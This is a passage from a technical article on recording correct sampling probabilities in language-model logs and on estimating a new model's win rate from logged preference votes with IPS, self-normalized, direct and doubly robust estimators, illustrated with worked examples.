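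Agarwal and colleagues had seen many faulty logs. On MSN, for example, editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm, and a typical system would then record the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice. To measure the effect of such errors, they took a day of MSN data, trained a policy on 80% of it and tested it on the rest. With correct data, the performance they estimated in training was within 5% of the test result. When they overrode the actions in 10% of the training records, the two differed by a factor of 3.0. When they reset users' browsing history to default values in 20% of the records, as if another process had changed it before training, the two differed by a factor of 1.2.

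Those policies chose among a few dozen articles, so the factors don't apply to language models, but the same mistakes are easy to make. A safety tool might rewrite an answer after sampling, or the log might contain a link to a retrieved document that someone later edits.

The Decision Service also saved the policy's identifier and derived each random seed from the record's key, so engineers could replay any decision. A seed is less useful for a language model, because the probabilities can vary slightly with the number of requests the server is handling at once.

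### Raw probabilities and sampling probabilities

The most common mistake is to save the model's raw token probabilities instead of the ones the server sampled from. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the server uses a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. The temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Top-p then removes the third token, because the first two now add up to more than 0.9.

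| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| After top-p 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The errors multiply along a response. If a response involves 100 such choices, with A chosen 80 times and B 20 times, its raw probability is about 3 million times smaller than its sampling probability. Its importance weight would then be 3 million times too large. (Correct weights average about 1, so a mistake of this size is easy to detect.)

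By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities from before temperature and penalties are applied, so a log that uses them will record the wrong sampling probabilities whenever the server changes the raw distribution. Setting `--logprobs-mode` to `processed_logprobs` returns the adjusted values instead. The documentation lists the default among the differences from the previous version, so an upgrade could change the meaning of a logged field without changing its name.

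Other engines and hosted APIs may follow either convention, and some APIs return no token probabilities. One way to check is to send a request with top-k set to 1. The server can then pick only the top token, whose sampling log-probability is 0, so a reported value below 0 must be the raw log-probability. If the API doesn't offer top-k, another way is to send the same prompt at two temperatures and see whether the reported probability of the same first token changes.

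The raw values generally can't be corrected afterward from the sampled tokens alone. In the table, a token with a raw probability of 0.6 has a probability of 0.783 after temperature is applied. If the remaining 0.4 were spread evenly over 400 tokens, the probability after temperature would be 0.999. The raw and sampling probabilities match only when the temperature is 1 and nothing else alters the distribution. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled under these conditions in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* so that they could compare the probabilities from two engines directly.

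The target policy has decoding settings too, and its probability in the numerator of the weight has to include them.

### Saving a total or every token

An importance weight for a whole response needs only the total log-probability, which takes 4 bytes to store. For a 500-token response, saving the log-probability of every token takes 2,000 bytes, and saving the token IDs takes another 2,000. The French government's log has about 250,000 votes. If each vote compared two such responses, the token log-probabilities and IDs would take 2 GB in total.

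Recording each token's log probability is worth the extra space because an analyst can add the values up later but can't recover them from a total. With the token values, an analyst can find the token that caused an extreme weight, cap each token's weight, or treat each turn of a conversation separately. The token values also make some bugs obvious, such as a list of log probabilities that is shorter than the list of tokens.

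Log-probabilities should be stored as 32-bit numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256. Rounding a total log-probability of −150.5 to −150 changes the weight by a factor of 1.6. Rounding the log-probabilities of individual tokens can also cause problems. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a method that caps token weights. For very confident tokens, the cap became narrower than the resolution of the stored log-probabilities, so the method was correcting rounding errors. This reduced the trained model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 34.8% to 29.0% until they set a floor on the cap.

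Some systems save log-probabilities for more than the sampled token. Li and colleagues saved them for the sampler's 128 most probable tokens at each step, which makes it possible to compare two policies' distributions more closely. With token IDs, that would take about 0.5 MB for a 500-token response. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) saves only the sampled token's log-probability. This is enough to compute importance weights and to mix responses from several versions of a model in one training batch, but the divergence between policies can only be approximated.

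### Recording or recomputing

Anyone who has kept the checkpoint can compute the probability of every token in an old response with one pass through the model, since the tokens are already known. Qi and colleagues estimate that this kind of pass adds about 25% to the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

However, companies usually generate text with one engine and train with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. That order depends on the software, the hardware and how many requests the server is processing together.

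The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which token is most probable. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training engine's most probable token after "states" was a colon and a line break, at 56%. If we recomputed the logged response's propensity with the training engine under greedy decoding, we would get zero, even though the response was generated. Top-p sampling can cause the same contradiction when a token is near the cutoff.

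The problem is worse for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding error can make the router pick a different expert. Ma and colleagues had one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and then ran the text through another. About 10% of the router choices differed, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Yu and colleagues, using a different model and other engines, found that only 8% of positions used the same experts in all 24 layers.

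Ma and colleagues report the mismatch as a Kullback-Leibler divergence per token, as does Zhang (2026) in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*. This is the average amount by which a token's log-probability in the training engine falls below its log-probability in the inference engine. The table multiplies this average by 500, for a 500-token response, and converts the result to the factor by which the recomputed propensity would be too small.

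| Model and setup | Divergence per token | Gap over 500 tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | 0.00064 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 in both engines (Zhang) | 0.00066 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Ma and colleagues) | 0.0015 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reusing the recorded expert choices (Ma and colleagues) | 0.00075 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 for inference and 8-bit numbers for training (Zhang) | 0.0083–0.0086 | 4.2–4.3 | 63–74 |

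These are averages, and single responses can be further off. If the gaps at different tokens are small and independent, the total in the first row has a standard deviation of about 0.8, and roughly four in ten responses would be off by more than a factor of two. The measurements come from mathematics problems and may differ for ordinary chat.

For an ordinary model at the same precision in both engines, recomputing is a reasonable fallback. The factor of 1.4 it introduces is far smaller than the factor of 3 million that comes from ignoring the decoding settings. Mixed precision is much riskier. A deployed service is more likely to have the reverse of the last row, with 8-bit numbers for inference and BF16 for training. Fakoor and colleagues trained a model this way with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and by the 30th iteration it scored below the untrained model on all five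 benchmarks. Their own method, which compares each token with its recorded log-probability and adapts to the size of the mismatch, stayed above the untrained model. More precise numbers also help. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16, a 16-bit format with more digits than BF16.

Recording the sampling probabilities corrects only the denominator of the weight, because the target policy's probability usually still comes from the training engine. In the experiments in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, training reward stayed around 0.93 when the training and inference engines matched exactly. With ordinary engines, it fell to about 0.4 with recorded probabilities and eventually collapsed to nearly zero with recomputed ones. In reinforcement learning every update builds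 on the errors of the last one, so a single DPO run on a fixed log would probably suffer less.

It therefore helps to record the probabilities and keep the checkpoint as well. With both, an analyst can split the logarithm of an importance weight $w$ into two parts, as Li and colleagues do for single tokens:

$$\log w = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}^{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}^{\text{train}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{log}}^{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}^{\text{infer}}(y \mid x)}.$$

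The superscripts show which engine computed each probability. The first term measures how the policy changed, and the second measures only the difference between the engines' probabilities. If the second term is large, it is safest to score the target policy in the inference engine too.

Logs for mixture-of-experts models can also include the router's choices of experts. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that packs these choices with the token IDs for training. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), storing them takes one 32-bit integer per layer and chosen expert for all but one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and picks eight experts in each, so a 500-token response needs about 0.77 MB, nearly 200 times as much as its token IDs and log-probabilities together. Saving the choices also doesn't remove the whole mismatch. Even at positions where all the expert choices matched,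 Yu and colleagues found about three times as much spread in the differences as in a model without experts. The choices are usually unnecessary in a log that already has the sampling probabilities.

### Hidden reasoning and tool results

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and users often see only the answer. Its probability is then a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could have led to it:

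$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many possible chains. The log-probabilities of the answer's tokens give only the last factor, and only for the one chain the model wrote.

Suppose the model that answers the question about the scuffed floor has just two ways of reasoning. It reasons about tenancy law 30% of the time and then recommends a letter with probability 0.9. Otherwise it reasons about cleaning and recommends a letter with probability 0.1. Overall, it recommends a letter 34% of the time. A newer model reasons about the law 60% of the time but is otherwise the same, so it recommends a letter 58% of the time. The correct importance weight for the letter is $0.58/0.34 \approx 1.71$. Calculating the weight from only the answer's tokens incorrectly gives 1, because the probability of the letter after each chain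 of reasoning is the same for both models.

The solution is to save the reasoning and treat it as part of the response. The weight is then $0.6/0.3 = 2$ when the old model's reasoning was about the law and $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$ when it was about cleaning. Of the letters in the log, 79% followed the first kind of reasoning and 21% the second, so their average weight is 1.71, the correct value. In general, the average of the joint weights over the reasoning that led to a given answer equals the weight we can't compute. But the joint weights vary more, so the estimate is noisier.

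The method also works only if the new model can produce the old reasoning. A model that reasons in another style, or not at all, may assign almost no probability to the old chains. These weights depend on the original reasoning tokens, so anyone using an API that returns only summaries of the reasoning can't compute them.

The model doesn't generate tool results, so their probabilities don't belong in the product, though the results stay in the context for later tokens. *T1* masks tool results in training for a similar reason. If both policies would get the same result from the same tool call, the result's probability cancels out of the weight. The result still has to be saved, because the same search may return something else next month.

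### Best-of-n, filters and edits

In *best-of-n* sampling, the server generates $n$ candidates and displays the one that a reward model scores highest. The propensity is the probability that this procedure displays a given response, which can differ greatly from the probability that the model generates it.

In the earlier example, the model writes answer A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the target policy, which gives each answer half the time, has a true approval rate of 65%. Now suppose the server draws four candidates and shows the one with the highest reward model score, and B always scores higher than A. Users see A only if all four candidates are A, so they see B with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. An analyst who uses 0.1 as the propensity gives each B a weight of 5 instead of the correct 1.45, and IPS estimates an approval rate of 156%.

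If no two responses have the same score, the correct propensity is

$$F(y)^n - \big(F(y) - \pi(y)\big)^n \approx n\, F(y)^{n-1}\, \pi(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ in one attempt, and $F(y)$ is the probability that one attempt scores no higher than $y$. The approximation applies when $\pi(y)$ is very small, as it is for any long response. With four candidates, users see the best possible response four times as often as the model writes it, but a response of median quality only half as often. To estimate $F(y)$ we need the scores of all the candidates, including the ones that nobody saw, and four scores give only a rough estimate.

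A simpler solution is to show the first candidate, whatever its score, for a small random share of requests and mark those records. Their propensities are the model's sampling probabilities. The Decision Service did something similar at MSN, where it picked a random article for a third of its decisions.

A filter's effect on response probabilities depends on what the server does after the filter blocks a response. Suppose the filter blocks 20% of the responses to some prompt. If the server tries again until a response passes, every acceptable response becomes $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as likely. If the server displays a fixed refusal instead, acceptable responses keep their original probabilities and the refusal has a probability of at least 0.2. The log should therefore include the number of attempts and any replacement text. If a response is edited, the log should include both the original tokens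 and the text the user saw, because the user votes on the edited text but the recorded probabilities are for the original tokens.

If a company drops records because of how people voted, the remaining votes no longer represent what users thought, and sampling probabilities can't correct for that. Li and colleagues recommend choosing training data without regard to the outcome.

### What public datasets record

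Like LMArena's release, other public preference datasets contain few of these fields. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, consists of pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. According to its documentation, one batch of the helpfulness data came mostly from best-of-16 sampling, but the records don't include the other candidates or their scores.

UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, gives the model name and system prompt for each response. OpenAI's dataset of human comparisons between summaries labels each summary with the policy that wrote it. Researchers can use these labels to group responses by source, and for an open model the labels provide some of the information needed to recompute the probabilities. But neither dataset includes the sampling probability of each token, and for a proprietary model nobody outside the company can recompute it.

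### Storage, privacy and model internals

The probabilities take up little space, but the context can be large. A request with 20,000 tokens of documents needs 80 KB for its token IDs alone. Since many requests share a system prompt, a company can save each version once and refer to it by an identifier, as long as nobody can change the saved copy. Agarwal and colleagues similarly reduced the size of their records by replacing repeated parts of the context with references.

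Privacy is a bigger concern. A complete record may contain a user's documents, the results of searches in their email, and reasoning about the user that the user never saw. Deleting the text and keeping the log-probabilities doesn't solve this, because computing the probability under a new policy requires the text. A company that has to delete conversations after 30 days can reweight them only for policies under which it has computed their probabilities by then. A company can also restrict who holds the data. One Decision Service customer that used the service to answer technical support questions ran it in its own account to protect privacy.

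Publishing the records could also reveal confidential details of the model. Token probabilities carry more information than the text alone, and a competitor could use them to train an imitation. Full contexts would expose system prompts, and the scores of rejected candidates would show which responses the company's reward model rates highly. A company could release only the total log probability of each response, which reveals less but is still enough to compute weights for whole responses. Replacing a confidential system prompt with a code would let researchers see which responses share a prompt, but they couldn't score those responses under a new policy without the prompt.

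## Estimating a new model's win rate from logged comparisons

A team that has recorded its sampling probabilities can use old votes to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to the old model's. It should do this before training on the log, because weighted training uses the same importance weights. A mistake in the weights is easier to find when evaluating one fixed model than after thousands of training steps have fitted the model to the mistake.

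### Inverse propensity scoring for pairs

The IPS formula for ratings needs one response and one outcome per record, but a vote compares two responses. Xu and colleagues derive a version for logs in which both responses came independently from one logging policy. Let $z$ be 1 if the voter prefers $y_1$ and 0 if the voter prefers $y_2$, and let $w(y) = \pi_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)$ be the importance weight. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, the expected value of $w(y_1)\,z$ is

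$$\sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi_{\text{log}}(y_1)\, \pi_{\text{log}}(y_2)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_1)}\, P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi_{\text{tgt}}(y_1)\, \pi_{\text{log}}(y_2)\, P(y_1 \succ y_2).$$

The propensity of $y_1$ cancels, which leaves the probability that a response from the target policy beats one from the logging policy. The same argument works for $w(y_2)(1 - z)$, so we can average the two:

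$$\hat{p}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2} \big[ w(y_1)\, z + w(y_2)\,(1 - z) \big].$$

When one response wins, one of the two terms is zero, so the record contributes half the winner's importance weight. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly one half. A tie can count as half a win for each response, with $z = 0.5$. The derivation doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, so the estimate is still valid if the votes form cycles.

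The formula has to change if two different models wrote the responses, as on the French government's site. The term $w(y_1)\,z$ then estimates the target policy's win rate against whichever policy wrote $y_2$, so an analyst who wants that win rate should use this term alone, without the factor of one half.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The logging policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the target policy does the reverse. Voters prefer B to A 70% of the time, and votes between identical answers split evenly between the two positions. The importance weight is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for A and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for B. A log of 1,000 pairs with exactly the expected proportions looks like this:

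| Pair | Records | Won by A | Won by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 640 | 640 | 0 |
| A and B | 320 | 96 | 224 |
| B and B | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 736 | 264 |
| Half the winner's weight | | 0.125 | 2 |
| Contribution to the sum | | 92 | 528 |

The estimate is $620/1{,}000 = 0.62$. We can check this against the true win rate, since we know both policies. The target policy gives B and the logging policy gives A in 64% of comparisons, and B wins 70% of these. They give the same answer in 32% of comparisons, each of which counts as half a win. In the remaining 4%, the target policy gives A and wins 30% of the time. The true win rate is therefore $0.448 + 0.16 + 0.012 = 0.62$.

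In a real log of this size, the proportions would vary by chance, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.026, which is small enough to conclude that people prefer the target policy.

The identical pairs have to stay in the calculation. If the team dropped them as uninformative, the remaining 320 records would give an estimate of 1.44, which is impossible for a win rate. The formula assumes two independent draws, so it doesn't hold for a service that never shows the same answer twice in a pair. Identical pairs almost never occur with long answers but can be common with short ones.

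### What the win rate doesn't measure

A model can have a higher average reward than another but a lower win rate. Suppose the logging policy's responses all have a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate whose responses all have a reward of 1 wins 73% of comparisons against it. A second candidate, whose responses have a reward of 5 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest, has an average reward of 2.6 but wins only 70%.

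The estimate also can't show which of two candidates voters would prefer in a direct comparison. In the earlier cycle, voters prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each in 70% of comparisons. If the logging policy almost always produces response 3, a candidate that always produces response 2 has a win rate of about 70%, and one that always produces response 1 has a win rate of about 30%. But voters comparing these two candidates directly would usually prefer response 1.

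Estimating wins against an opponent other than the logging policy requires a weight for each response. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) multiplies the target policy's importance weight for one response by the opponent's importance weight for the other. In the example with A and B, the target policy's win rate against an opponent that gives each answer half the time is 0.56. The 40 records with two B's account for more than a third of that estimate, because each has a combined weight of $4 \times 2.5 = 10$. The standard error rises from 0.026 to 0.032, and it would rise much further for policies that differ more.

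These estimates apply to the prompts in the log and the people who voted on them. If users picked the model themselves, comparing models by their logged scores can mislead, because the same traits can affect both which model people use and how they judge it (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026, *The Partial Testimony of Logs*).

### The mean-weight check

Suppose the model's raw probabilities for A and B were 2/3 and 1/3, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changed them to 0.8 and 0.2, but the log holds the raw values. The analyst then computes weights of 0.3 for A and 2.4 for B, and the estimated win rate falls from 0.62 to 0.43. The lower estimate is five standard errors below one half, so the team would confidently reject a model that people prefer.

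There is a simple check for this. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, note that if the propensities are correct, the expected importance weight is 1 for any target policy:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{log}}(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y)} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{tgt}}(y) = 1.$$

The check uses all responses, winning and losing, and doesn't require the votes. Our log contains 1,600 A's and 400 B's. The mean of the correct weights is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1$. The mean of the weights computed from the raw probabilities is $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 2.4 = 0.72$, about 15 standard errors too low.

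A mean weight of 1 doesn't prove that the propensities are right. If the target policy were the same model at a temperature of 1, its probabilities would equal the logged raw values, so every weight would be 1 and the log would pass the check. But the estimated win rate would be 0.50 instead of the true 0.53. Repeating the check with several very different target policies, even ones that nobody plans to deploy, can catch such errors. For example, the log fails the check when the target policy has B at 0.8.

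Lefortier and colleagues computed the mean importance weight on a log of 103 million advertising banners from Criteo, whose system had recorded its propensities. Their test policies chose products at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise followed the logging policy. For banners with one product, the mean weight fell from 1.000 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 0.982 at $\varepsilon = 1$. For banners with two products, it fell to 0.931. Both 99% confidence intervals at $\varepsilon = 1$ excluded 1.

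Those shortfalls can occur even when the propensities are correct. The rarest banner with two products had a propensity of about one in 340 million. When a few enormous weights account for much of the expected mean, a log that happens to contain too few of them gives a mean below 1, and the confidence interval is too narrow because it is calculated from the same incomplete sample. This can't be the reason in our example, because no weight is larger than 2.4. Long responses are much more like the banners, in that a few of their weights can be enormous.

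Criteo's dataset includes only a random 10% of the banners that nobody clicked, so Lefortier and colleagues counted each of these ten times. The same correction works for a preference log that is missing a known, random share of its ties.

### Self-normalized estimation

The *self-normalized* estimator divides the IPS estimate by the mean weight. For pairs this gives

$$\hat{p}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(y_{\text{winner}})}{\sum_i \big[ w(y_1) + w(y_2) \big]},$$

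which is the winners' share of all the weight in the log. Unlike the IPS estimate, it always lies between 0 and 1.

Self-normalization helps even when the propensities are correct. If a log contains too many B's by chance, the numerator and the denominator are both too large, so much of the error cancels. In the example, the standard error falls from 0.026 to 0.016, about what IPS would achieve with 2.7 times as many votes.

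Self-normalization is less good at correcting wrong propensities. With the raw probabilities, the estimate is $0.427/0.72 = 0.59$, which favors the right policy but is still too low. Dividing by the mean weight removes any error that multiplies all the weights by the same number, but here the temperature also changed their proportions. B's weight should be 16 times A's, and the raw probabilities make it only 8 times A's. A team that reported only the self-normalized estimate would also hide the mean of 0.72 that revealed the problem. Lefortier and colleagues likewise advise against relying on one estimate, and warn that self-normalization "can fail catastrophically" when the variance is very high and the log underestimates the mean weight.

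*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) proves that, in large samples, using estimated propensities gives a lower variance than using the true ones. For example, if B had a 20% chance of being sampled but made up 22% of the log, dividing by 0.22 instead of 0.2 would compensate for the excess. The paper also reports narrower confidence intervals on data from a Japanese advertising company. The method works for a small set of advertisements that each appear many times. But a language model might write a given paragraph only once, so its frequency in the log provides almost no information about its propensity.

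### The direct method

The *direct method* estimates the win rate without using propensities. An analyst trains a preference model $\hat{g}(y, y')$ to predict the chance that voters prefer $y$ to $y'$, generates new responses from the target policy, and uses the model to compare them with the logged responses. The average prediction is the estimated win rate.

The accuracy of the direct method's estimate depends on the preference model. Suppose that in the example the model predicts that B beats A in 60% of comparisons when the true share is 70%. The direct method then gives 0.56 instead of 0.62. Collecting more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain that such errors are likely because analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy. The model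 may then be accurate for responses that the old policy often gave but inaccurate for those that the target policy often gives.

### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the direct method and uses the logged votes to correct it. Dudík and colleagues analyze it for single outcomes, and Xu and colleagues adapt it to pairs:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{DR}} = \hat{p}_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2} \big[ w(y_1) - w(y_2) \big] \big[ z - \hat{g}(y_1, y_2) \big].$$

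The last bracket is the difference between the vote and the prediction. The formula contains a difference of weights because it uses each vote twice, once for each response. If $y_1$ did better than the model predicted, $y_2$ did worse by the same amount. This requires the two predictions for a pair to add up to 1, so that $\hat{g}(y_2, y_1) = 1 - \hat{g}(y_1, y_2)$.

The estimator needs only the preference model or the weights to be correct. If the preference model is correct, votes differ from its predictions only by chance, so the correction averages to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the correction is an IPS estimate of the preference model's error on the target policy's responses, so adding it removes the direct method's error.

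In the example, only the 320 mixed pairs contribute to the correction, because the answers in the other pairs are identical and have equal weights. B wins 10 percentage points more often than the preference model predicts, and half the difference in weights is $(4 - 0.25)/2 = 1.875$. The correction is $0.32 \times 1.875 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, which raises the estimate from 0.56 to 0.62. The table compares the estimators on the same log.

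| Estimator | Correct propensities | Raw probabilities by mistake | Standard error, correct propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.026 |
| Self-normalized IPS | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.016 |
| Direct method, model predicts 60% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 60% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.016 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 70% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.015 |

The direct method has by far the smallest standard error and is the only one that is wrong with correct propensities. (Its standard error treats the preference model as fixed, as analysts often do in practice.)

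When both components are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. The direct method is off by 0.06 here, and the raw probabilities make the difference in weights 44% too small, so the doubly robust estimate is off by $0.06 \times 0.44 \approx 0.026$. Xu and colleagues prove a general bound of this form, so two moderately good components can give a very good estimate.

A team without a preference model can set every prediction to 50%. Each record then contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}[w(y_{\text{winner}}) - w(y_{\text{loser}})]$. In the example, the estimate is again 0.62, with a standard error of 0.016. Most of the gain over plain IPS comes from no longer counting identical pairs as evidence, which doesn't require a model.

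Dudík and colleagues caution that neither component is usually accurate in practice. Recording the sampling probabilities, which they call "perfect logging", makes one of them correct by design. A team that does this can use a mediocre preference model, or a language model as a judge, without biasing the win-rate estimate.

This guarantee holds on average over many possible logs, but *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how the estimate from a single log can go wrong. If the target policy rarely produces anything like the logged responses, as is common with long text, almost every weight in the log is close to zero. The correction then nearly vanishes, and the doubly robust estimate is little better than the direct method. Occasionally a log contains a response with a very large weight, and the estimate is far off in some other direction.

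### Tests with known or measured answers

Xu and colleagues tested double robustness in a setting where they knew the true win rate. They fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-Neo 125M, on IMDb movie reviews and had it complete pairs of reviews from their first five words. They used a sentiment classifier to generate votes, with more positive reviews more likely to win, and then trained a target policy on these votes with DPO. They put the target policy's true win rate at 0.681 by generating new reviews from both policies and comparing them.

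To make the preference model wrong, they replaced its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. To make the weights wrong, they took the propensities from the model before fine-tuning instead of the model that wrote the reviews. Over 500 simulations, the error was by far the largest when both components were wrong, and it barely fell beyond 800 pairs. It was much smaller when one component was correct, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were correct.

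They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the square roots of their reported mean squared errors, so the values are on the same scale as a win rate.

| Components | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong propensities | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
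| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

In the second row, the propensities are correct, so in theory the error should keep shrinking, but it stays at 0.129 from 2,000 pairs to 3,000. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 to limit the variance, and a capped weight is no longer correct. In the third row, the preference model was the same classifier that produced the votes, so the direct method alone would have been nearly exact, and the wrong weights only added noise. An error of 0.13 could make a true win rate of 0.6 look like a loss, so even though one correct component can be enough in theory, the estimate may still be too inaccurate to use.

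Schweisthal and colleagues tested the same three approaches on best-of-$N$ sampling, with $N$ up to 256. They estimated each importance weight from the rank of the response's score among extra generated responses, so they needed no token probabilities. The outcome was whether each answer to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. The tests covered three language models and two reward models, with 3,973 logged prompts.

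At $N = 256$, the direct method's 95% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide and never contained the true accuracy. IPS intervals contained it 92–95% of the time but were 63 to 74 points wide, which made them almost useless. Doubly robust intervals were 13 to 36 points wide and contained it 75–90% of the time. The direct method still had the smallest typical error in all six combinations, because its bias was smaller than the other methods' noise. The weights at this setting were so uneven that the log carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted prompts.

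Noise is a particular problem when a team picks the best of several candidates, because chance has often inflated the highest estimate. In one of the six combinations, any $N$ above 1 reduced accuracy. Choosing the $N$ with the highest IPS or doubly robust estimate led to a worse policy in about three quarters of the repetitions. Schweisthal and colleagues then chose $N$ by the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement, and kept $N = 1$ if no lower end was above zero. This reduced the share of harmful choices to 1% with IPS and 14% with the doubly robust estimator.

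Xiang and colleagues used comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and the RewardBench 2 benchmark to estimate models' win rates against a pool of opponents from votes on other models. Token probabilities weren't available, so they trained a classifier to tell the old responses from the new ones and converted its output into weights. With these weights, IPS was off by 0.26 to 0.41 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.07 to 0.13. A large language model judge, with no correction from votes, was off by 0.15 to 0.23. The votes therefore helped even with poor weights, but only when combined with a preference model. Their own method, which matches old and new responses by similarity of meaning, was off by 0.01 to 0.10.

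### An earlier formulation with ranked lists

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) had already applied these ideas to logs in which a policy produces an ordered list of $K$ different responses and a person reorders it. The paper defines a policy's value as the probability that its first response is the person's favorite. With two responses, this is how often the policy ranks them as the person does. In the example, the logging policy would list A first 80% of the time, so its value would be $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$, whereas its win rate against itself is 0.5 by definition.

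Ordinary IPS weights each record by how likely the two policies were to produce the whole list in that order. Bhargava and colleagues noticed that the order is unnecessary if it doesn't affect the person's ranking. Their estimator, SetIPS, weights each record by how likely each policy was to produce the set of responses shown, in any order. It applies this weight to the probability that the target policy would list the person's favorite first, given that set. If the set contains every possible response, both policies produce it with certainty and the weight is 1. In the example, a list of two different answers always contains A and B, so SetIPS would need no propensities, while ordinary IPS would use weights of 0.25 and 4.

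In simulations with seven possible responses, a doubly robust version of SetIPS was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. When errors were added to the reward model, the direct method became less accurate than the IPS methods. Another experiment used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses from popular language models to each prompt, with Phi-3 treated as the logging policy and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the policies to evaluate. Ordinary IPS was the least accurate for every list length, and SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two. For pairs, the direct method did well because the best two responses to most prompts were almost evenly matched, so predicting 50% was nearly right.

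Both models' probabilities in this test were rescaled to sum to 1 over the seven responses. This keeps the weights far less extreme than they would be for free text, where SetIPS would first need a list of every response the models might give.

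## Training on reweighted preference logs

The win-rate estimators assess one fixed policy. Training searches many policies and keeps the one with the best score, so it tends to select policies whose scores are overestimated. Counterfactual risk minimization (CRM) adds safeguards to IPS against this error. A reweighted DPO loss instead uses importance weights to change which votes the model fits most closely.

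### From IPS to CRM

Swaminathan and Joachims start from the IPS estimate but replace each record's outcome with a loss, so lower is better. Minimizing this estimate alone can produce a very bad policy, and how bad depends on the scale of the losses.

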